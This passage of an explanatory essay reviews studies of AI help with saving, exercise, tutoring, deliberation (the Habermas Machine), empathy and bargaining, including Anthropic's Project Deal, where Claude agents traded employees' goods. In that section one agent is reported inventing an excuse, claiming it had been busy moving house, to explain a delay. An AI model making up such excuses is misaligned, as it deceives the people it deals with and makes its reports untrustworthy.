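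An AI system with access to a bank account could do something similar by moving money on payday and raising the amount after a pay rise. The person would need to agree only once, which avoids the problem of follow-through. This doesn't require much intelligence. Exercise is harder to help with because people have to do it themselves.

### Fifty-four ways to get people to the gym

People can know that exercise is good for them without knowing how to make themselves do it. Katherine Milkman and colleagues studied this problem in a 2021 "megastudy", a very large trial that tests many ideas at once on the same kind of people. *Megastudies* reports that 30 scientists from 15 American universities, working in small teams, designed 54 four-week programmes for 61,293 gym members. The programmes used things such as reminders, planning tools and small rewards.

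About 45% of the 54 four-week programmes significantly increased gym visits while they ran, by 9–27%. A 27% increase would take someone from ten visits a month to nearly thirteen. The best programme paid people a small bonus for returning after a missed workout. Only 8% of the programmes, or about four, had a measurable effect afterwards.

Milkman and colleagues also asked outsiders, including experts, to predict the results. The outsiders' forecasts were far too optimistic and essentially unrelated to which programmes worked best.

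That might mean much better predictions are possible. The average attendance of about 1,100 people, roughly the number in each programme, should be easier to predict than one person's life because individual illnesses and holidays mostly cancel out. The experts also had little evidence to use. Duckworth and Milkman (2022) explain in *A guide to megastudies* that researchers usually test one idea at a time, so little is known about which approach works best in a given setting. A superintelligence reading the same literature would have the same gap in its data, though it might infer more from the data it had.

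But the programmes may also have differed too little for anyone to predict their ranking. Suppose that all 54 had the same modest effect, just large enough to detect about half the time. About half would have appeared to work, and chance alone would have determined the ranking, so no forecaster could have predicted it. The simplest test would be to run the same programmes again. If the same ones came out on top, there would be real differences for an AI system to learn.

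Even perfect predictions would only help people choose among existing programmes, nearly all of which had no measurable effect once they ended. Designing a programme with lasting effects would be more valuable. The experts' failure suggests that a lack of insight could be limiting progress here after all, because nobody seems to know a reliable way to turn a good intention into a habit.

### An app against human coaches

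A coach might help people when a four-week programme does not. In a randomised trial published in 2025, Nestoras Mathioudakis and colleagues tested this with 368 overweight American adults who had prediabetes (blood sugar that is high but not yet in the diabetic range). They referred half to an app that used AI to personalise its daily notifications and had no human coach. They referred the other half to a standard diabetes prevention programme with human coaches, which held 16 weekly sessions and then met every two to four weeks. Both programmes encouraged people to lose weight and exercise.

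Participants succeeded if, after a year, their blood sugar was still below the diabetic range and they had met at least one of three goals: losing 5% of their weight, losing 4% while exercising for at least 150 minutes a week, or lowering their average blood sugar by a set amount. According to *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, 31.7% of the app group and 31.9% of the coached group succeeded. The trial was large enough that the app was unlikely to be more than about 8 percentage points worse than coaching.

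An app could help people who can't get a coach, because it costs little per extra user and has no waiting list. The app-based programme also seems to have been easier to start and stick with than the coached one. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reports that 93% of the app group began the programme and 64% completed it, compared with 83% and 50% of the coached group.

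The app's programme had a completion rate nearly 14 percentage points higher than the human coaches' programme, but its users were no more likely to meet the target, which is slightly disappointing. Perhaps the extra finishers were less committed, or human coaches were slightly more helpful to the people who stayed. About two-thirds of people in each group missed the target.

The trial had no untreated group, so equal results could also mean that neither programme did much. An older trial, Alive-PD, makes that less likely. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes the trial's fully automated programme, which set weekly goals by email, web and phone. After six months, its users had lost more weight than people getting usual care. Their average blood sugar on the standard long-term measure had fallen by 0.26 percentage points, compared with 0.18 for usual care, a small but real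 difference.

These results suggest that a machine can do much of a coach's job, but they don't show that a more intelligent coach would do better. Most people missed the target whether they used an app or a trained human coach, even though the two are very different advisers. This may be because any adviser can do only so much for someone who is tired, hungry and at home with a full fridge.

### Tutors that students don't use

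Three trials of AI tutors reported results in 2026. The most encouraging is Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), which enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone between October and December 2025. Half the classes used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later Gemini 3.0 Pro, in two of their four weekly lessons. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, students worked in pairs with the AI tutor, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

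Scores in those classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The plausible range was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Stronger students benefited more. Based on the trend Google reports, a student who started one standard deviation above average would have gained about 0.45 standard deviations, and one who started equally far below average only about 0.06. These gains also include the effect of tablets, computers and paired work, which the other classes didn't get.

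Students could hardly avoid using the tutor, because the teacher had built the lesson around it. About 69% of them used it for the full 12 hours that Google had requested.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students who were behind in mathematics at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. For two school years, randomly chosen year groups spent their daily catch-up sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website where an optional AI tutor called Khanmigo was one click away. Other year groups kept their usual lessons, which often included practice software without an AI tutor.

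The students with access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly the gain expected from earlier research on Khan Academy without the tutor. Almost all of them tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and asked for its help in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but students used Khanmigo no more than before.

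*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people studying material from the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools, to AI tutoring, human tutoring or no tutoring, and found that the AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology already works for keen students who want a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way.

### Lower grades at a university

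The third trial seems to show harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. They randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add a study assistant based on GPT-4o to their course websites. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant than in other sections of the same course, and participation in online activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

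The drop in grades probably did not come from students letting the assistant think for them, because few of them used it. In his critique, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those did so only once. If the whole drop had come from users, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations, which would take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class.

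That isn't believable, so something else must explain most of the result. Instructors who added the assistant may have led students to think any AI system was acceptable, including ones that simply wrote the answers. Chance is also plausible, because with 30 instructors, a few strict markers in one group could shift the average. The trial is therefore weak evidence that using a tutor lowers grades, though it is good evidence that offering one doesn't guarantee an improvement.

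A later trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), found the opposite. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and scores, mostly from supervised exams on paper, rose by 0.32 standard deviations. As in Sierra Leone, the teachers decided how AI would fit into the course, which may matter more than how capable the model is.

### What constant reminders could add

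An AI system could remind people far more often than a teacher or coach can, and could choose when to do it. Reminders help with some things. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* describes a trial of nearly 690,000 people in which two text messages before a doctor's appointment raised vaccination rates by 5%. Meyer, Page and colleagues found in *Let's Chat* that messages from a simple chatbot raised university students' final grades and their use of tutoring.

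These reminders prompted specific steps that students and patients might have forgotten. Forgetting is less often the problem with a daily run or a page of algebra. In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), young children had set times for using an AI reading tutor, but nearly half never used it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. When adults sat with the children and encouraged them, use rose by one to four minutes, but the children's reading didn't improve.

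A much more capable system might detect that someone has skipped two runs and suggest a ten-minute walk with a friend who lives nearby. This resembles the gym programme that rewarded people for coming back after a missed workout, and it might work better than a fixed daily message. But people can silence a phone, and probably will if it keeps prompting them to do things they don't enjoy. Unlike reminders, drugs that change appetite or attention might make the task itself easier.

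### The cost of relying on AI

A system can also help too much with study. Software can transfer money into a savings account just as well as the saver can, but a student who lets an AI system solve the practice problems loses the practice. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with about 1,000 high school students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Students who used an ordinary version of GPT-4 solved more problems during practice but did 17% worse than the control group on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave guidance instead of answers almost eliminated the harm.

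Other experiments have found no such loss. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, some with ordinary AI tools. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took without help, and the gain was still there a week later. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) found that students learned more with unrestricted access to an AI tutor than when they had to read the material by themselves first.

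The difference may lie in what the students were learning. Someone who asks an AI system about an unfamiliar topic still has to read the answer, which is much of the learning, while someone who asks it to solve an equation can copy the result without understanding it. A more capable system would more often give students a correct answer to copy, but it could also be better at judging when to withhold one. Which effect matters more will depend partly on which systems students choose, and students facing a deadline may not choose one that withholds answers.

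Saving, exercise and study mostly fail the third of the five conditions, because people know what to do but don't do it or, with saving, sometimes can't afford to. Study can also fail the fourth condition when a student has an AI system do the homework, because the homework gets done but the student learns less.

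## Finding common ground between people who disagree

Settling a disagreement takes at least two people, whereas a person who wants to save more has to change only their own behaviour. Settling it can mean understanding the other person, feeling understood, or agreeing. Suppose a brother and sister disagree about whether their mother should move into a care home. The sister understands her brother's view if she could state it in a way he would accept. He feels understood if he believes she understands his view, even if she doesn't. They agree only if they come to want the same thing. She may understand that he is exhausted from doing all the night visits and still oppose the move.

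### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI system for finding agreement is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which writes statements that a divided group can endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 adults in the UK, usually in groups of five, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

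Each group member first writes a short paragraph privately on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model uses these paragraphs to draft perhaps 32 possible group statements. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how much that person would agree with each draft, which gives a predicted ranking of the drafts for every member.

The system then runs a simulated election with these rankings, using a voting rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Without that rule, if three people liked the same idea but each ranked a different version of it first, a draft that only the other two liked could win.

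The members rank the leading drafts themselves, and each writes a private criticism of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the members vote again. One question takes about 15 minutes, and the members never talk to each other. Some human mediators work similarly, meeting each side privately before proposing something both might accept.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), reports that the simulated election contributed most to the system's success. Predicting what each person would accept therefore seems to have mattered more than writing well. The system used Chinchilla, a language model, with extra training for this task. It appeared to do better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had only written instructions.

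### Agreement before and after

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus if the group preferred their statement. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. This lead over amateurs is modest, and professional mediators might have done better. Speed is probably the machine's more important advantage, since it took seconds and people took several minutes.

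The researchers measured agreement by asking people before and after each discussion whether they agreed with a position, then subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's. A group that splits four to one scores 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points. When one person in a group of five joins the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so the average gain was equivalent to one person joining the majority in every five discussions. In the first of three main experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

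Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statements. They came no closer to agreement, so reading what others thought was not enough. But the machine may not have been essential, because opinions also seemed to converge when people preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's.

Tessler and colleagues then held an online citizens' assembly, in which 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions in spring 2023. On five of the questions, opinion tended to move the same way across the groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. Most participants had probably been arguing about Brexit for seven years, so mediation may mainly affect weakly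 held opinions.

### Later experiments and the problem of attendance

An AI system can also prepare people to talk to each other directly. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Before their group discussions, some talked to a chatbot that helped them think through their own position without pushing them towards any view. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a quality index than those of people who hadn't reflected beforehand, and 0.27 higher than those of people who had reflected without help. The benefit was largest in groups that disagreed.

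People who used the chatbot also reported more empathy for those who disagreed with them and a deeper understanding of opposing arguments. However, people are poor judges of how well they understand someone. The finding would be more convincing if they could state the other side's case in terms the other side accepted.

Using such systems more widely is harder because people have limited time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save a lot of time, but two representatives could reach an agreement without the people they represent understanding each other any better.

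*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, and those sceptical of AI were especially reluctant. If sceptics stay away, a statement that everyone present endorses may have less public support than it appears to.

Faster mediation could still be valuable. Tessler and colleagues describe in their 2026 essay how American patients, doctors and officials took 20 years to agree on a new formula for allocating donated kidneys. Many people on the waiting list at the start would not have lived to benefit from it.

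### Rephrasing an argument about guns

Other researchers have tried to make people feel understood without seeking agreement. For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022 and paired people who disagreed about gun laws to chat online. In some pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model.

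Before that person sent a message, the assistant regularly suggested three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The writer could send any of them, edit one, or keep the original. People accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. The new messages were warmer but covered the same topics as the originals.

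People whose partners used the assistant rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. They also became more willing to respect people on the other side of the gun debate. This gain was about 2.5 points after at least one suggestion and about 6 points in the longest conversations. The assistant's users showed a similar gain in respect, though they didn't find the conversation any better.

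Opinions about gun laws changed no more than in the control group. Argyle and colleagues had expected this and regard it as reassuring, because it suggests that the assistant didn't manipulate anyone. But when the researchers contacted people again nearly three months later, they found that the gains in respect had not lasted.

The trial also shows how people can feel understood without being understood. A sender can click on "I can see you care a lot about this issue" without having thought about the issue from the other side. The increase in senders' respect suggests that some of them did more than click, but the researchers didn't test what either person had learned about the other's reasons.

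### When people learn that a machine wrote the reply

People can also turn to AI instead of each other for understanding. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), a study by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, participants described a difficult situation in their lives and received a reply from a person or a chatbot. Each reply was labelled as human or AI, sometimes falsely. The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard than human replies, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, these effects roughly cancelled out, so accurately labelled replies from people and AI did equally well.

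In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues isolated the effect of who people think wrote a reply. They gave people AI-written replies and told some of them that a person had written the reply. According to Hebrew University's summary of the nine studies, which had more than 6,000 participants, people found the replies more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. Even people who believed a human had replied rated the reply lower if they suspected that AI had helped.

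The difference came mainly from replies that stressed shared feeling and care. This makes sense, because a reader can judge understanding from the reply alone. If the writer correctly works out that someone is less upset about losing a promotion than about who got it, the insight is the same whether the writer is a person or a machine. But words that are evidence of care when they come from a friend aren't when they come from a machine. A friend who listens until one in the morning has given up some sleep, could have done something else, and will probably ask next week how things are going.

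Who sends a message matters even more in a quarrel. The sister in the care home dispute may already have had sympathy from a dozen people, but she wants her brother to understand. His apology is useful partly because she can learn from it how he is likely to behave next time. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that people view messages with an AI label as "less diagnostic of the sender's moral character". A superintelligence could write him a perfect apology, but if she knew where it came from, she would learn little about him. If everyone had such a system, even sincere apologies might become less convincing.

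### Whether the label will keep mattering

Better models alone don't seem to remove the effect. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), a small student project, repeated one of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model than the original GPT-4. Among 272 people, believing that a human had written the reply raised its empathy rating by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. Chance could explain the difference. The effect was again weaker for understanding someone's feelings than for sharing them or wanting to help.

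Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) found a much weaker effect in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, in which 641 people rated advice to a friend facing a break-up. On a five-point scale, the quality of GPT-4's advice averaged 4.13 when labelled as human and 3.91 when labelled as AI, while human advice averaged 3.64 even when correctly labelled. The label's effect did not meet the researchers' standard for statistical significance. But these raters were judging advice for somebody else, and may have cared less about who wrote it than the person receiving it would.

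People favour AI less in their choices than in their ratings. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports three experiments in which people imagined an event and chose a human or AI reply, knowing which was which. They chose the human 57–62% of the time, yet rated GPT-4o's replies as more empathic. The ratings gap was about 0.8 points in an experiment where student assistants wrote the human replies, but about 0.2 where the human replies came from trained crisis responders and other people whose writing had scored well.

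Not having another person involved helps some people. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) found in several experiments that people who had suffered a minor slight worried less about being judged when support came from AI, and felt better as a result. People also expected little empathy from AI, so its replies exceeded their expectations. The researchers warn that this may change as people get used to AI support.

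Experience with AI seems to change what people want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in another. People rated AI clearly above the stranger only if they had originally asked for AI. But whatever their initial preference, talking to AI made them more likely to choose it for a future conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to AI preferred it, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

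In a longer study, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Among those assigned to personal topics, the share who would discuss personal matters with AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who would discuss them with a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Among those assigned to impersonal topics, neither share changed much. This suggests that the label may matter less as people talk to AI about personal matters more. Shi and colleagues measured people's stated preferences, not how their friendships fared, so the study doesn't show that these conversations are a good substitute for a friend.

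This is less of a problem for the Habermas Machine. Participants knew an algorithm had written the group statements and still endorsed them, probably because they wanted a fair summary and didn't need the mediator to care about them.

### Bland statements, lost minorities and steering

A system that searches for statements everyone will endorse may find vague ones. Almost any group would endorse "Public services should be affordable and well funded", but that wouldn't settle their disagreements. *AI can help humans find common ground* reports results that fit this worry. In 66.6% of discussions, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph did, and in 60.3% they said their view hadn't changed. Both must have been true in at least a quarter of cases. The machine may have put these participants' opinions into better words,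 or its statements may have been vague enough to fit opinions they already held.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a continuing disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion. Outside judges also found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', which suggests that the machine's statements weren't mostly platitudes.

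*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a deeper version of the objection from the critic Volpe, who argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should be organised around reaching it. A good argument about the care home might leave the brother and sister further apart but clearer about why, which would be a failure by the Habermas Machine's standard.

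The evidence on minorities is more reassuring. The researchers used software to place each opinion and statement on a line between the two sides. The minority made up 29% of a group on average and had 29% of the weight in the first statements. Revising the statements in response to criticism raised that weight to 36%, more than the minority's share of the group. But this method measures only how far a statement leans towards each side, and a statement can lean towards the dissenters while omitting their best reason. Outside judges did not find the machine any better than human mediators at including the minority's view. People's opinions also moved towards the majority somewhat more often than away from it.

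A mediator who writes the statement can also steer the group. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups in the citizens' assembly moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way. They found no statistically significant link, but the estimate was positive and the assembly was small, so the test can't rule out some steering. It would miss subtler influence too, such as always presenting a tax as a cost and never as a way to pay for something.

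Palomo Hernández, another critic discussed in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, argues that the choice of training data, target and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues largely accept that such choices matter, and see an advantage in making them explicit. An earlier version of the system could weigh everyone equally or consider only the most dissatisfied member. Anyone can inspect a rule like that, whereas a human mediator's sympathies are hard to see. This is a better defence of the voting rule than of the whole system, because the rule only chooses among drafts, and the language model that writes them is much harder to inspect.

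*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues concede that private mediation doesn't let people read each other's faces or form relationships. Strangers discussing the voting age may not miss this much, but flatmates who settle a cleaning rota through a machine might, because they have to go on living together.

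### How much was misunderstanding?

In these experiments, explaining people's views to each other mostly didn't bring them much closer together, which suggests that misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed. People who read each other's opinions moved no closer, and people who felt better understood in the gun debate kept their positions. Even with the Habermas Machine, more than 60% of groups in the first main experiment were not unanimous at the end.

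The people who only read opinions may still have misunderstood them, since the paragraphs averaged only 65 words. A group statement could also show common ground that is hard to see in five separate paragraphs. But even if the whole eight-point gain came from clearing up misunderstandings, most of the disagreement would remain. Some of it presumably reflects different values, and some reflects conflicting interests, which a clearer explanation can make more obvious.

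Misunderstanding probably contributes more to opponents' hostility than to their disagreement about policy, since a few rephrased messages increased respect without changing anyone's mind about guns. It may matter more in private quarrels, which are often about what somebody meant. A wife who thinks her husband forgot her birthday because he doesn't care may stop being angry when she learns he had the date wrong. These experiments mostly involved strangers discussing public policy, so they can't show how often clearing up a misunderstanding ends a private quarrel.

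Attempts to reach agreement most often fail the first of the five conditions, because there may be no statement that people with incompatible aims would all accept. Attempts to increase respect fail the fourth condition when the improvement fades within months. AI-written apologies may eventually fail the fifth, if recipients come to trust all apologies less because AI-written ones have become common.

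## Bargaining when each side hides what it wants

People who gave the Habermas Machine their opinions had little reason to lie about them, but people who are bargaining often have a reason to hide what they want. Suppose a tenant has to leave her flat four months early and would pay up to £900 to get out of the lease. Her landlord knows someone who wants the flat, so he would accept as little as £400 to release her. Any payment in between would suit both. But if she admits how badly she needs to go, he will ask for nearly £900, and if he mentions the other tenant, she will offer little more than £400. So she says she might stay after all, he says flats are hard to let, and they may never agree.

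Each side in a negotiation has private information, which is knowledge of its own wishes or circumstances that it may gain by hiding. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that under fairly ordinary conditions, private information will prevent some worthwhile deals however the two sides bargain.

### Why honesty has to be paid for

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem concerns a seller and a buyer bargaining over one object. Each knows what the object is worth to them but knows only how likely each possible value is for the other. The two ranges of possible values overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance whether a sale makes sense. Either person can refuse to take part if they expect to lose, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no procedure can ensure that the object is sold whenever the buyer values it more than the seller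 does.

In the standard example, the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the two traded whenever the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost, they would trade half the time, and their combined gain would average 1/6, counting occasions without a sale as zero.

Suppose a mediator asks the buyer and seller what the object is worth to them and promises a sale whenever the buyer's figure is higher. A buyer who reports 0.7 gets the object 70% of the time. A buyer who values it at 0.8 could also report 0.7. She would get the object just as often and on the same terms, but it would be worth 0.1 more to her, so her average gain would be 0.07 higher than that of a buyer who really values it at 0.7. For her to have no reason to lie, reporting 0.8 must also give her an average gain at least 0.07 higher than that buyer's.

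The same applies at every step up from zero. Adding up these tiny steps shows that a buyer with value v must gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 across all buyers. Sellers must gain another 1/6 on average for the same reason. Keeping both sides honest therefore requires an average total gain of at least 1/3, but the trades create only 1/6, so someone else would have to supply the other 1/6.

Without that money, the mediator has to give up some sales. Under the best self-financing scheme, a sale happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. The chance of a sale falls by about 44%, from 1/2 to 9/32, but the average gain falls by only about 16%, from 1/6 to 9/64, because the lost sales are those with the smallest gains.

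One simple bargaining procedure works well. Both people name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. The seller asks for more than the item is worth to them, and the buyer offers less. Suppose prices can go up to £1,000 and a piano is worth £400 to its owner and £600 to the buyer. The owner's best strategy is to ask for £517 and the buyer's is to offer £483, so there is no sale. If the piano is worth £300 to the owner and £700 to the buyer, they name £450 and £550 and trade at £500.

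### Why a cleverer mediator doesn't help

The limit covers every possible procedure, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. Under any procedure, each person could tell an assistant their true value and have it bargain exactly as they would have. The result would be the same, and nobody would gain by lying to the assistant, since that would only make it bargain worse for them. Every procedure is therefore equivalent to one with honest reports, which economists call the revelation principle. The calculation above applies to all procedures with honest reports, so it applies to every procedure.

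A superintelligent mediator could find the best scheme sooner, but the benefit would be modest. A mediator who offers both people a take-it-or-leave-it price of 0.5 achieves an average gain of 1/8, or 75% of the ideal. The best possible scheme adds only nine percentage points. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed more generally that a fixed price can capture at least half of the possible gains, provided the typical seller's cost is below the typical buyer's value.

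A mediator run for profit would do worse than the posted price. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that a broker earns most by arranging a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, which happens one time in eight. The total gain is then half of the ideal, and the broker keeps half of that. How a company makes its money therefore matters to anyone who expects its AI system to settle their disputes.

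Real people don't bargain as skilfully as the theorem assumes, but Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, found broadly similar limits for people who think only a few steps ahead. The main new possibility was that the mediator could exploit people's predictable mistakes about each other, which few would want from a mediator they had to trust.

### Changing the conditions

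A mediator could do better if the conditions changed. For example, it might infer the hidden values from data, and it wouldn't need exact figures. If it knew from records that the buyer's value was at least 0.6 and the seller's cost at most 0.5, a price of 0.55 would always suit both. Greater intelligence could help a lot here, because a system that read someone's messages, searches and bank statements could narrow the range of possible values far more than a stranger.

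This help requires people to give up privacy, and they may find it hard to refuse. If careful eaters show an insurer their shopping in return for a discount, the insurer may conclude that everyone who declines eats badly. People would also start to control what goes into their records. The tenant might not search for removal firms until the landlord had named his price. And if she would pay £900, a mediator with that information could help him ask for £890.

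Linking several decisions requires less prying. Suppose two flatmates both want the living room on Saturdays. The room is worth 3 to a flatmate with guests and 1 to a flatmate without. Each has guests half the time, and neither knows the other's plans. If the room goes to whoever claims to have guests, both will always claim it and a coin toss will decide, for an average value of 2 per Saturday. If both were honest, the average would be 2.5. Now suppose they settle two Saturdays at once, and each must claim guests on exactly one. If they pick the same Saturday, they toss a coin for each of the two. Someone with guests on only one Saturday does best to tell the truth, and the average rises to 2.25, half of the possible improvement, without any payment.

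Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 2007 that such rationing approaches the ideal as the number of linked decisions grows. But it needs many similar decisions with a known pattern, and it is unfair to a flatmate who happens to have guests every week. Linking different kinds of decision is harder. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026), two people negotiate over only two assets, yet each side's private information takes three numbers to describe instead of one.

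Repeated dealings can also discourage lying if lies eventually come to light, since a plumber caught inventing a rival offer may lose a regular customer. But honesty can also weaken someone's position in later negotiations. If a landlady admits that she would have accepted £800 a month, her tenant will bring up that figure when the lease comes up for renewal.

An outside subsidy would solve the problem completely, but in the standard example it would have to average 1/6, which is as much as the trades create. That makes sense only if somebody else benefits, such as parents who would pay for peace between their children. A subsidy also invites fraud. In the simplest scheme, the buyer pays the seller's reported cost, the seller receives the buyer's reported value, and the outsider covers the difference. Two friends could report a cost of 0 and a value of 1, then split the outsider's payment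 of 1.

Having more buyers and sellers also helps. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a long line of research showing that trade approaches full efficiency as their numbers grow. That helps someone selling a sofa, who can look for other buyers, but not two sisters arguing over their late father's watch, who can only bargain with each other. Finally, a scheme could compel people to take part. Economists have designed schemes that always lead to the right trade without a subsidy, but these need compulsion because some participants would expect to lose by joining.

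### Confiding after the price is settled

People can sometimes avoid the problem by waiting to reveal a preference until they have settled the price. Once the tenant and landlord have agreed on £650, her urgency can no longer raise the price, so she can safely mention that she would like to leave on a Sunday.

In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had 344 Americans negotiate in pairs in January 2026. Each pair negotiated the sale of a web address from a geography teacher, who had bought it by mistake, to a small business owner. In half of the pairs, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person confidentially and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted it.

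Both people accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). It left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 and added other terms, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 16% of these pairs had included any such terms on their own. People who had this help rated their satisfaction with the final deal 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for people without it. Earlier software that suggested improvements did much worse. In one study, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it, partly because they had to start negotiating again.

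These look like shared gains, since nobody had to give up money for them. But the comparison group had no interview, and some people may simply have enjoyed the attention or liked hearing that the new deal was better for everyone. Some of the added clauses may also have been worth very little. This kind of help comes only after people have agreed, so it can't help when private information prevents a deal.

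### AI agents that haggle for their owners

In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents trade its employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 volunteers each received a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Without consulting them, their agents advertised, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The owners then exchanged the actual goods. Afterwards, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

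Some of the failures were odd. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, blamed a delay on having been busy moving into a new place.

The company also ran three other versions of the market, in which nobody exchanged goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for about $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same person for $38. The people the models represented didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated both models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 who had each model once preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain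 aggressively made no detectable difference.

Each dollar that Opus won on price came from the person on the other side, so the advantage would cancel out if both people had Opus. Opus users also closed about two more deals each, which would be a shared gain if those deals wouldn't otherwise have happened, but there is little sign of that in the totals. One all-Opus market, whose deals people carried out, produced 186 deals. The other three markets averaged about 199, and two of those were roughly half Haiku. Many of the extra deals may therefore have been taken from people with Haiku, the weaker model.

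### Does the stronger model win?

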